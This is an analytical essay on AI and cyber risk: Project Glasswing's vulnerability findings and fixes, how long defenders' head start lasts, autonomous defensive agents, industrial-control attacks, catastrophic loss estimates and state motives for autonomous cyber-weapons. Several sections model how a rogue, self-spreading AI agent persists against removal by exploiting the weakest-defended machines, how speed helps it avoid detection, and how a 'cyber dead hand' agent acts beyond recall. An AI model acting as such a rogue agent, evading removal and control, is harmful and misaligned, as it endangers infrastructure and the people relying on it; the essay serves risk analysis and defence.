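Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected similar abilities to spread before long, so it set up Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access first. The project started with about 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

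In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

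Results were much weaker for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in such projects, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087, most of them without an outside review, to maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anthropic adds that a released fix may not be widely installed.

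Garrity thinks even these figures overstate the project's success. He counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor.

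Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so competes with Anthropic for attention, but Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's own records.

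The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone has become. The number of fixes is a better measure, and it is rising slowly. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September and 629 in November. At about 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports still open in November, though many of those will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

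Companies that control their own code can fix vulnerabilities much faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 using Claude Security, a tool built on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses repairing their own software, without having to wait for volunteers. Glasswing seems to have helped organisations that already had capable engineers, and to have given overstretched ones more work.

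### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers have a comparable one. On AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April performance on the network in about November 2026, around the time Anthropic counted 629 fixes.

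AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open-weight model seven months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about a third as long. When the closed model can do work that takes an expert 12 hours, the open-weight one could do work that takes a little over four.

The seven-month lag is a rough estimate because it comes from one weakly defended network. Open-weight models might be further behind at attacking hardened networks or finding the subtle flaws that Mythos Preview found. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where no company will notice, so once such a model has a skill, any attacker with enough hardware can use it.

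The head start over some attackers is much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same network by May, weeks after Mythos Preview. A government that had its own comparable model, or stole the weights of one, would not have to wait for an open-weight release.

A short head start helps defenders more if AI models tend to find the same flaws, because defenders who search first with a strong model would remove many of the flaws that a weaker model would later find for attackers. If different models find different flaws, defenders could fix thousands and still leave many for attackers to find. In 18 cases in Garrity's analysis, someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which is a small piece of evidence for overlap. In the November ledger, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates, although Anthropic's own models may have found many of these flaws twice.

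### Defence without people

Defenders can also use agents. Some search code for flaws and write fixes, and others attack their owner's network to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Agents that watch a network and immediately isolate a machine, cancel a stolen login or block a connection would be the most useful against a fast-moving agent. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning may be too late.

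There are early signs that this can work. At a bank taking part in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is a single case reported by the model's maker, and the bank's staff were involved. There is much less public evidence about agents that defend a network entirely on their own than about agents that attack one.

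A defensive agent also makes mistakes at machine speed. Suppose an agent checks each of a company's 10,000 computers once a day and wrongly detects an intruder in one check out of 10,000. It will cut off about 365 healthy computers a year. If intruders get into a dozen computers that year and the agent catches every one, 97 per cent of the computers it cuts off will be healthy. An office can probably tolerate losing one laptop a day, but a hospital or a power company may not be able to if the machine runs something important.

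Security software has already caused damage on a large scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. The Code Red worm infected less than a twentieth as many machines and had to break into each of them, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had given its software deep access in advance. An AI agent with similar access and the freedom to choose its own actions could do comparable harm by misjudging a situation.

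Attackers can also provoke such mistakes. An intruder who knows how a defensive agent decides could leave false signs of infection on a healthy server to make the agent shut it down. The agent also has to read material the attacker wrote, including emails and files, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Owners can limit these risks by letting agents act alone only where an error would do little harm and be easy to undo. An agent might isolate office computers immediately but ask an engineer before touching a pump controller. This is sensible, but it makes defence slowest where an attack could do the most harm.

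### How much advantage a rogue agent needs

A rogue agent trying to survive has to beat only the weakest defences among the machines that could run it, whereas a spy agency that wants one ministry's secrets has to beat that ministry's defences. AI could therefore help defenders more than attackers overall and still leave the agent enough machines to run on.

In the earlier example of 1,000 suitable machines, the population settled at about 870 copies when defenders removed half of them every 11 days. If the owners of 700 machines make them completely secure and the owners of the other 300 do nothing, the agent has fewer targets, and its growth rate falls in proportion because most of its attempts fail. The population still settles at about 170 copies.

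At that rate of removal, the agent would die out only if owners secured a little over 87 per cent of the machines. If defenders also removed copies twice as fast, about 75 per cent would be enough. Defence therefore does not have to be perfect, but it has to reach the owners who are worst at it, since further improvement at Google or Microsoft would hardly change the result.

The comparison is more favourable to defenders if one considers who owns these machines. An agent that needs a powerful GPU will mostly have to find one in data centres and technology companies, which tend to have better security than a small manufacturer. Some powerful GPUs are in neglected places, such as old cryptocurrency farms, but these may make up much less than an eighth of the total. The defenders' advantage shrinks as capable models start to fit on ordinary gaming computers, whose owners are harder to reach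 and have no security staff.

A rogue agent can attack machines that couldn't run it, such as those of a water company with no GPU. Better security at data centres would make it harder for the agent to persist, while better security at utilities would limit what it could do in the meantime. So far, AI has helped defenders at data centres much more than those at utilities.

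## From breached computers to catastrophic losses

An agent can take over ten thousand computers without hurting anyone. To cause losses on Posner's scale, it would have to reach many important systems quickly, disable them, stop their owners from restarting them, and do this to systems that other services need. Past attacks and software failures have done some of these things, but none has done all four on a large scale.

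### From access to harm

One fault can disable millions of computers at once if they run the same software. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, forcing airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone appointments. But the update erased nothing, so staff could restore the machines, often by hand, and almost all were working again within about a week.

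NotPetya reached fewer computers but made recovery much harder. In June 2017 Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed the data on infected computers and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because no key could restore the files. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Lennart Maschmeyer, 2021) cites one expert's estimate that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone.

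Failures also spread to organisations that the attacker never touched. *Counting the economic cost*, a report from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, describes how the loss of a payments network disrupts industries, supply chains and infrastructure that can't operate without it. A power failure can spread further, because water pumps, phone masts and filling stations all need electricity, and the engineers who restore it need phones and fuel.

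Sometimes the victim shuts down the service. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office network in 2021, the company stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching its control systems. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of petrol.

### Why access to a plant is not enough

An attacker who erases the information on an office computer has already done the damage, but one who gains access to an industrial control system may still be unable to affect the physical process it runs. The system's core components are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and operate valves or switches according to a stored program. Engineers watch the process on a screen and can step in. In many plants, separate protective devices cut the power or release pressure when conditions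 become unsafe, whatever the PLCs are doing.

*PLCBench* (2026), which tests AI agents against real controllers, is built around the difficulty of turning a valid command into physical harm. The command may change something that doesn't matter to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or its effect may not last long enough to do harm. For example, if an agent switches off a pump at a waterworks, a full water tower can keep supplying people for hours, and the controller may soon restart the pump because a sensor shows the water level falling.

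To break equipment, an attacker has to know what the machinery can tolerate and how the controllers, protective devices and staff will respond. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that digital commands alone can do it, by wrecking a large diesel generator. Stuxnet led Iran to scrap about 1,000 centrifuges, according to Chin, but took five years to develop. Its makers seem to have chosen slow, hidden damage over one spectacular failure because Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and could have returned to full production within months of an obvious attack.

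Plants also differ from one another much more than office computers do. A worm can exploit one flaw in Windows on a million machines, but two waterworks may have different controllers, programs and pumps. An attacker who has learned to damage one may have to start again at the other.

### Two power cuts in Ukraine

The best-documented attacks on a power grid show how much work comes after the break-in. In May 2014 the hacking group Sandworm sent employees of electricity companies emails about Ukraine's railways with an attachment, which someone opened. Maschmeyer reports that the group needed another five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, and 14 more months to learn how to operate it.

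On 23 December 2015 the attackers entered commands by hand to disconnect about 30 substations. They flooded the companies' phone lines with calls, and 90 minutes later tried to delete the data on the affected computers to delay recovery. About 230,000 people lost power, which staff restored within six hours by switching to manual control. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it.

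A year later Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with more advanced malware that could, in theory, have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting a few days. But the attackers had misunderstood how the control system handled network addresses, so some of their commands were meaningless. The grid company had learned from the first attack and restored power in 75 minutes.

### Agents in simulated and real plants

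AI agents have recently begun to get past the stage where Sandworm spent most of its time. On UK AISI's seven-step industrial range, "Cooling Tower", both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in May. This supported AISI's earlier warning that the first version's failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

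In Booz Allen's laboratory tests, agents moved machinery they had not seen before, which suggests that agents can also learn an unfamiliar plant quickly. *PLCBench*, published in August 2026, sets a higher standard by testing whether an agent can use access to a controller to cause a lasting physical effect, not just move a machine for a moment.

Even a lasting effect in a test is weak evidence of how long customers would be without power, because that depends on whether staff can isolate the controllers and run the plant by hand. Neither "Cooling Tower" nor Booz Allen's laboratory had engineers on duty to do this. A useful next test would let an agent attack while a trained crew tried to restore service, and would record how long the crew took.

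### How far past losses fall short

Dubber and Lazar cite $14 billion in losses from WannaCry and NotPetya. The usual estimates are about $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Parametrix, an outage insurer, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure directly cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The table compares these losses with the tsunami that Posner placed at the bottom of his scale.

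| Event | Economic loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $4 billion | None confirmed |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large American companies only | None confirmed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | None confirmed |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | About $10 billion | More than 200,000 |

NotPetya did about as much financial damage as the tsunami. The tsunami was a catastrophe because of the people it killed, so a comparison has to include deaths.

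One way to compare deaths with financial losses is to assign a dollar value to each death. At $10 million per death, close to the figure American regulators use, 200,000 deaths come to $2 trillion. That is about 140 times the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya.

The gap is wider if we count only deaths. The economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The tsunami killed about 3,000 times as many people as even the higher estimate. Chin uses a stricter definition of catastrophe, with several million deaths as one example, which makes the gap at least ten times wider again. A cyber attack could close the gap indirectly by setting off a nuclear crisis.

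A larger version of NotPetya would not easily cause $2 trillion in losses. About 75 per cent of NotPetya's targets were in Ukraine, so if it disabled 500,000 computers there, it disabled roughly 670,000 worldwide, at an average loss of $15,000 each. At the same average, an attack that destroyed data on as many computers as the CrowdStrike update crashed would cause a loss of about $130 billion, or about a fifteenth of $2 trillion. The true loss might be higher, because companies rely partly on suppliers and specialists to recover, and these would be struggling at the same time.

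### The largest modelled loss

Insurers have modelled much larger losses than any attack has caused. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack that disables a major payments system. The world economy loses $2.2 trillion over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme. The average, weighted by likelihood, is $3.5 trillion, of which the United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

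Lloyd's average loss is 250 times the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya, and even the mildest version slightly exceeds the $2 trillion equivalent of Posner's tsunami. The comparison with the tsunami is loose because Lloyd's measures lost economic output, while the $2 trillion is a monetary value placed on lives. Under Posner's definition, catastrophic losses often, but not always, have a large non-monetary part, so a loss of trillions might qualify without many deaths.

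The model estimates the cost of such an attack, but it is weak evidence that one could happen. Lloyd's acknowledges that attacks of this kind "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. The probabilities are hard to interpret because Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32 per cent chance over five years but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would mean about 3.3 per cent every year. If the yearly figure is right, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times the published $140 billion.

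### A regional power failure

The length of a power failure affects the damage at least as much as the number of people it reaches. Suppose an agent cuts power to a region of ten million people who each produce $50,000 of goods and services a year, or about $1.4 billion a day in total. The table shows what happens if power returns after hours, days or weeks.

| Power returns after | Output at risk | What else fails | Deaths, at rates from past outages |
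|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $0.3 billion | Trains, shops and lifts; hospitals run on generators | Probably fewer than 30 |
| 2 days | $2.7 billion | Phone masts, filling stations, refrigerated food, water in tall buildings | About 200 |
| 12 weeks | $115 billion | Generators without fuel or parts, sewage treatment, supplies of medicine | About 9,000 |

The output figures are rough because some firms would keep working or catch up later, while others would lose more than their output from frozen pipes or spoiled stock.

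The death figures are based on two past outages. When New York lost power for up to 29 hours in August 2003, about 90 more people died than usual in a city of eight million. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, households went without electricity for 84 days on average. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths among the island's 3.3 million people. The death rates per person per day without power were similar, but Puerto Rico's outage lasted about 70 times as long.

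At Puerto Rico's death rate, an outage would reach Posner's 200,000 deaths if it left about 220 million people without power for 12 weeks. That is nearly 1,000 times as many people as the 2015 attack in Ukraine affected, for more than 300 times as long. If the same 220 million people lost power for six hours, the daily death rates from New York and Puerto Rico suggest 500 to 600 deaths.

These figures could be too high or too low. The hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads, which raised the death toll. But Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, and a country whose neighbours had also lost power might get none. A cold winter would also cause more deaths.

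An attack on enough equipment can turn a short outage into a long one. Suppose a power company has 15 repair crews, and each needs two hours to reach a substation and reconnect it by hand. If an attack disconnects 30 substations, as one did in Ukraine, the crews finish in four hours. If it disconnects 3,000, they need nearly 17 days. Ten companies that each lost 30 substations would still recover in four hours, because each has its own crews. An agent that reached many companies would therefore prolong the outage only if it also disconnected many more substations within individual companies.

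Damage to equipment that is hard to replace would take longer to repair. Large transformers often take a year or more to build and deliver. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge modelled an attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated a loss of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. An agent that nobody could remove might also prolong an outage without breaking anything, by attacking again each time engineers reconnected their computers.

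### The case for limited harm

Many scholars of conflict doubt that cyber attacks can do this much damage. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, force an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose. He argued that no known cyber attack met all three conditions, and that politically motivated attacks were instead sabotage, espionage or subversion (undermining an opponent's authority). Rid also pointed out that code has no explosive charge, so it can hurt people only through something already dangerous at the target, such as a turbine or a chemical tank.

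The point about code matters more here than the definition of war. A power failure can kill people whether or not it counts as war, and a rogue agent may have no political purpose. But the agent still needs dangerous machinery or a service people can't live without, and the owners of both have had decades to protect them against ordinary faults.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay drew similar conclusions from the best-known case of physical damage caused by a cyberattack. He argued that Stuxnet's complexity favoured powerful states and made defence more feasible than people generally assumed. The attackers also faced great technical and social uncertainty about whether it would work. Many writers had instead taken Stuxnet as proof that the internet gives weak states a cheap weapon against strong ones.

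Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation for why cyber attacks disappoint. He argues that attackers face a "subversive trilemma" between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the others. Speed is how soon an operation produces effects. Intensity combines how badly it hits each target with how many it hits. Control covers the attackers' command of the target system and of the effects they cause through it.

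The trade-off arises because a cyber attack works through the victim's own systems and so has to stay hidden until it takes effect. As Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare, a victim who discovers the operation can cancel stolen logins, fix the flaws and remove the malware. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target. A larger effect takes longer to prepare and carries more risk of discovery or unintended damage.

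He tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | They had overlooked the commission's backups |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff restored power by hand |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power | They made errors, and staff restored power by hand |
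| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 0.5 per cent off Ukraine's economic output | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to sanctions |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Limits on its spread kept it small |

NotPetya and BadRabbit are the best pair to compare because they shared most of their code. Sandworm made BadRabbit's encryption reversible and had it spread only when people clicked on a fake update. BadRabbit avoided significant collateral damage but achieved almost nothing.

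Five operations in one conflict, four of them attributed to the same group, are a small sample. Maschmeyer also measures whether an operation helped Russia achieve its goals, not how much harm it did. By his standard NotPetya was of doubtful value, since Ukraine kept its pro-European policy and Russia incurred sanctions, but it still caused about $10 billion in losses worldwide. In a reply to a critique by Healey (2022), Maschmeyer (2022) argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That may deter a government from relying on them, but it would not reduce the damage from an attack that had escaped its makers' control.

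### What automation changes

Agents probably weaken the tradeoff between speed and intensity. Sandworm spent most of its 19 months reaching the control systems and learning how they worked, and agents now do both quickly in laboratories. A government can also run many copies of an agent at once, whereas Sandworm had a limited number of skilled people.

Speed makes a larger attack easier to hide. Suppose an attacker wants to black out 30 power companies at once, and each company has a 10 per cent chance per month of discovering the intruder. If preparation takes a month, the chance that no company notices is only 4 per cent. If it takes two days, the chance is 81 per cent. These figures assume that an agent working 15 times as fast is no more likely to be discovered on any given day, which may overstate the attacker's chances.

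Some of the delay comes from people rather than technology. An article in War on the Rocks uses Maschmeyer's trilemma to explain why US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. According to the article, the cause is an organisation designed for patient intelligence work. Automation would do little to speed up approvals, but a rogue agent would avoid that delay because it doesn't need approval.

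Agents may also make fewer mistakes of the kind that spoiled the 2016 attack. An agent that tested its guesses about unfamiliar systems, as the two Astra models did on "Zero Energy", might have noticed that its commands were going to the wrong addresses. But testing guesses on a live control system is risky, because a switch that opens unexpectedly will alert the operators.

Governments accept a smaller or slower attack in return for control, because they want to avoid hitting their own companies or provoking sanctions. A rogue agent indifferent to side effects can do without some of that control and spread as widely as NotPetya did.

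Although an indifferent agent doesn't have to limit its effects, it still needs the other half of what Maschmeyer means by control, which is enough command of the target system to produce them. It could therefore wipe millions of office computers with little preparation. To keep a region without power for weeks, it would still have to understand the equipment at each company and defeat the people trying to restore power. Automation makes the first kind of attack more likely than the second, and the losses so far suggest that wiping computers would be extremely expensive but would not reach Posner's scale.

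### Shortening the outage

Since the length of an outage matters so much, measures that speed up recovery can prevent a catastrophe even if they don't keep the agent out. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into segments, keeping manual controls, and maintaining backups that don't depend on the network. They acknowledge that these measures aren't new. Owners often neglect them because they are expensive, or because they trust their existing defences too much.

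Manual control has the best record, since it ended both Ukrainian power cuts within hours. Soviet-era equipment helped the 2015 victims because staff could still operate it by hand. Newer plants may have fewer manual controls and fewer employees who have used them. The faster recovery in 2016 suggests experience helps, though the two attacks also differed in scale.

Offline backups can save an organisation from permanent loss. Ukraine's election commission restored its systems from backups before polling day in 2014. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that managed access to the network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline, and without it rebuilding would have taken much longer. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while staff handled most of the usual cargo by hand.

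Spare equipment matters most if an agent breaks something. A power company with a spare transformer might replace a ruined one in weeks instead of waiting a year or more. Few cyber attacks have destroyed machinery, so the evidence from them is indirect, but Stuxnet's makers seem to have decided that sudden destruction would achieve little because Iran had spare centrifuges.

The case for segmentation is also partly indirect. A barrier between the office network and the controls limits how many systems an attacker can disable, and the earlier models got no further than the office side of "Cooling Tower". The barrier also lets a company keep operating while it cleans its office computers. Colonial Pipeline did not trust its separation enough to keep operating, so it shut down its fuel pipeline after an attack on its office computers.

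None of these measures removes the agent, and engineers can't safely reconnect their computers while it is still in the network. A company may therefore have to work by hand until the clean-up is finished. More than two months after the 2015 attack, Ukrainian control centres were not fully working and staff were still operating switches manually. They could keep this up for about 30 substations, but a company that had lost control of 3,000 would need many more trained people than most employ.

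## Why states would build these weapons and why restraint is hard

One reason a government might want autonomous agents is that skilled attackers are scarce. This is partly why attacks on infrastructure have often disappointed the governments that ordered them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyber operations became cruder within weeks, as its teams used up the tools they had prepared and turned to easier targets. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the HACCA report, argues that autonomous agents would ease this shortage considerably.

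### What a government would gain

A destructive cyber attack usually takes months of preparation for a specific target, so a government has to start before it knows whether it will want the attack. With an agent that could prepare in days, it could wait for a crisis before deciding whether to attack. Some governments also hack for money. North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and agents could run more thefts at once.

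An agent that can work without a connection to its operators leaves defenders less to trace, and it can keep working if a war cuts the cables. It could also read files on the victim's computers and send back only the valuable ones. Spies today often have to copy files in bulk, which is one way they get caught.

Dubber and Lazar see coercion as the main reason states would build these weapons. They argue that governments already threaten one another's infrastructure because the prospect of mass civilian harm puts strong pressure on an opponent, and that AI agents will have the same targets. But hacking has a poor record as a means of coercion. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 produced political concessions only 4 per cent of the time, usually alongside sanctions or military threats.

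Secrecy explains much of this. A state can show a missile to its rivals and still use it later, but a rival that learns of an intruder in its power grid can remove the intruder. AI agents might reduce this problem, but they would not eliminate it. For example, a government with hidden access to 300 companies could reveal its access to one as a demonstration and keep its access to the others.

States hack mostly to spy. In one dataset of publicly attributed state operations, espionage made up about 60 per cent, disruption 28 per cent and more serious damage 11 per cent. The first autonomous agents will therefore probably be built for espionage. This weakens Dubber and Lazar's claim about targets but doesn't refute it, because an agent that has spent months studying a power company's network for intelligence has already done much of the work needed to attack it.

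### The cyber dead hand

The second motive in Dubber and Lazar's account is automatic retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, that could pass on nuclear launch orders even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. A "cyber dead hand" would be an agent that attacks a rival's infrastructure if the government that deployed it is destroyed or cut off from the internet. Such an agent might appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar give no evidence that any state is building one.

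Such a system would deter only rivals who knew about it, and those rivals would search for it. It would also lose its hidden access as companies replaced equipment and fixed flaws, so the agent would have to keep breaking into networks throughout peacetime.

The agent would also have to decide whether its government was really gone. From inside a foreign network, a damaged undersea cable or a long power cut could look much like the government's collapse. If one system has a 1 per cent chance each year of triggering by mistake, the chance of at least one false retaliation over 20 years is 18 per cent. If ten countries each have such a system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance over the same period is 87 per cent.

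A dead hand is also meant to keep attacking when nobody is left to call it off. Once triggered, it would be a rogue agent by design, even if it followed its orders perfectly.

The best-known claim about a real system of automatic retaliation comes from Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recounts his allegation that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, had a programme called MonsterMind that was on its way to becoming an autonomous cyber system. Snowden said there were indications that it could strike back instantly at the apparent source of an attack, and he warned that a mistake could start an accidental war. No public evidence has confirmed that MonsterMind could retaliate automatically,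 or that the NSA ever used it to do so.

### Reasons to hold back

Governments also have selfish reasons for caution. A weapon that spreads can hit the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A destructive attack reveals the intruder, so a government can lose access that its spies might have used for years. The victim may also retaliate by other means.

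Early agents may also be a poor investment. The HACCA researchers estimate that developing one would require tens of millions of dollars in computing, plus scarce experts and secret data. If rivals could catch up within months, the United States and China might decide that the advantage was too brief to justify the cost. They might instead buy parts of the system, such as an implant that selects which files to steal, and leave people in charge of the campaign.

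These reasons will not restrain every government equally. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that smaller wars could push governments and armed groups to field AI systems before making them safe, because time and resources are short. The paper describes this part of its analysis as speculative. The effect depends on how much safety measures reduce performance, and commanders may prefer a weapon that behaves predictably.

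Even a cautious government may build an agent because it keeps the whole benefit and shares the danger with everyone else. Suppose ten countries would each gain 10 points from having an agent, but each agent creates a risk of escape that costs every country, including the builder, 3 points on average. A country that builds one gains a net 7 points, whatever the others do. But if all ten build one, each gains 10 and loses 30, which leaves them all worse off than if none had. The numbers are invented, but a country has a reason to build whenever its gain exceeds its own share of the risk its agent creates.

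### What governments are known to be doing

In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. Disruption could mean anything from shutting down a criminal's server to attacking a foreign army, so this isn't proof that the United States is building an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for national security work. American forces used cyber operations alongside military operations in Iran and Venezuela, but Just Security does not claim that autonomous agents ran them.

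China's best-documented experiment is the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. The group behind it, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, relied on an American company's commercial service even though the company could see what the group was doing. The group may have had no Chinese alternative as good, or it may have cared little about being exposed.

Governments have also begun to treat the models themselves as strategic goods. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that, in early July 2026, required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and in practice disabled the models for every customer.

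None of this confirms that an autonomous cyber-weapon is in service, and in 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence of one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, most of whom thought attackers had adopted AI only gradually. Phishing and stolen passwords still worked, so attackers had little reason to switch. But the meeting took place two months before Anthropic detected the campaign that used Claude, and secret programmes would leave little public evidence anyway.

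### How state tools spread

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who its members were. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. WannaCry, an attack that the American and British governments blame on North Korea, used EternalBlue within four weeks. NotPetya, a Russian attack, used it in June, and together the two attacks caused billions of dollars in damage.

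A leaked agent could stay useful for longer than a leaked exploit like EternalBlue. EternalBlue no longer worked on a computer once Microsoft's fix was installed, while an agent could look for another way in. Dubber and Lazar argue that someone who had only the model's weights could rebuild the whole weapon. This is a little too strong, since the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested relied heavily on the software around its model. But writing that software costs much less than training a leading model.

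The capability may also spread without a leak. In a timeline the HACCA researchers call illustrative, only the United States and China can afford the first such agents. Within one to three years, countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea can run them, and perhaps organised criminals can too. Within three to seven years, a skilled individual can do so for a few thousand dollars. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months on some hacking tests, so a theft might only bring these dates forward.

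Legitimate security products are another source of attack tools. Security firms use a program called Cobalt Strike to test their clients' defences by imitating attacks, and criminals use pirated copies. Mandiant found Cobalt Strike in 28 per cent of the intrusions it observed in 2021. Several companies now sell AI agents for the same kind of testing.

Some governments might give agents to contractors or friendly criminals to be able to deny involvement. Dubber and Lazar advise against this because such groups may lack discipline and technical safeguards. Members of APT41, a group of Chinese state contractors, have attacked video game companies for their own profit, so a government can't assume its contractors will use a weapon only as instructed.

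### Finding out who did it

As more groups obtain similar agents, it becomes harder to tell whose agent carried out an attack. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), describe attribution as work at several levels, from the technical details of an intrusion to the political judgement of who is responsible. Roughly, investigators have to identify a machine, then a group, then a government. They become more certain as they put in time and skill.

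| Question | Usual evidence | Many groups run the same model | Nobody directs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Network records, seized servers | Little change | Little change, but the machine's owner may be another victim |
| Which group? | Habits, shared code, working hours | Habits may identify the model but not its user | Traces may lead to the builders, who no longer run it |
| Which government? | Motive, intelligence sources, choice of target | Intelligence sources matter more | A government may have launched it but can't stop it |

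Evidence about which group launched an attack would weaken most if many groups used the same open-weight model. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects, and one habit appears in 90 per cent of the first group's attacks but 10 per cent of the others'. Finding that habit raises the probability that the first group is responsible from 20 to 69 per cent. If all five groups run the same model and the habit comes from the model, finding it leaves the probability at 20 per cent.

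An agent could also imitate another group. Russian military hackers tried this by hand in 2018, when they attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false signs of North Korean authorship. Researchers found the forgery within weeks. An agent could plant superficial clues with much less effort, for example by writing in Korean and working only during Korean office hours, but a group's deeper technical habits might be harder to copy.

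Even identifying an agent may not reveal the person behind it. Csernatoni and Pawlak use the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It soon had 1.5 million agent accounts but only about 17,000 human operators, or nearly 90 agents for each person.

Deterrence relies on an attacker who fears punishment and can choose to stop. Governments may have no threat that would deter a rogue agent, and the state that launched it can't call it off. The threat of punishment could still make governments more careful about launching an agent. But after an escape, it gives them a reason to keep quiet, just when other countries most need to know how the agent works. A government could also order an attack and then claim that its agent had gone rogue.

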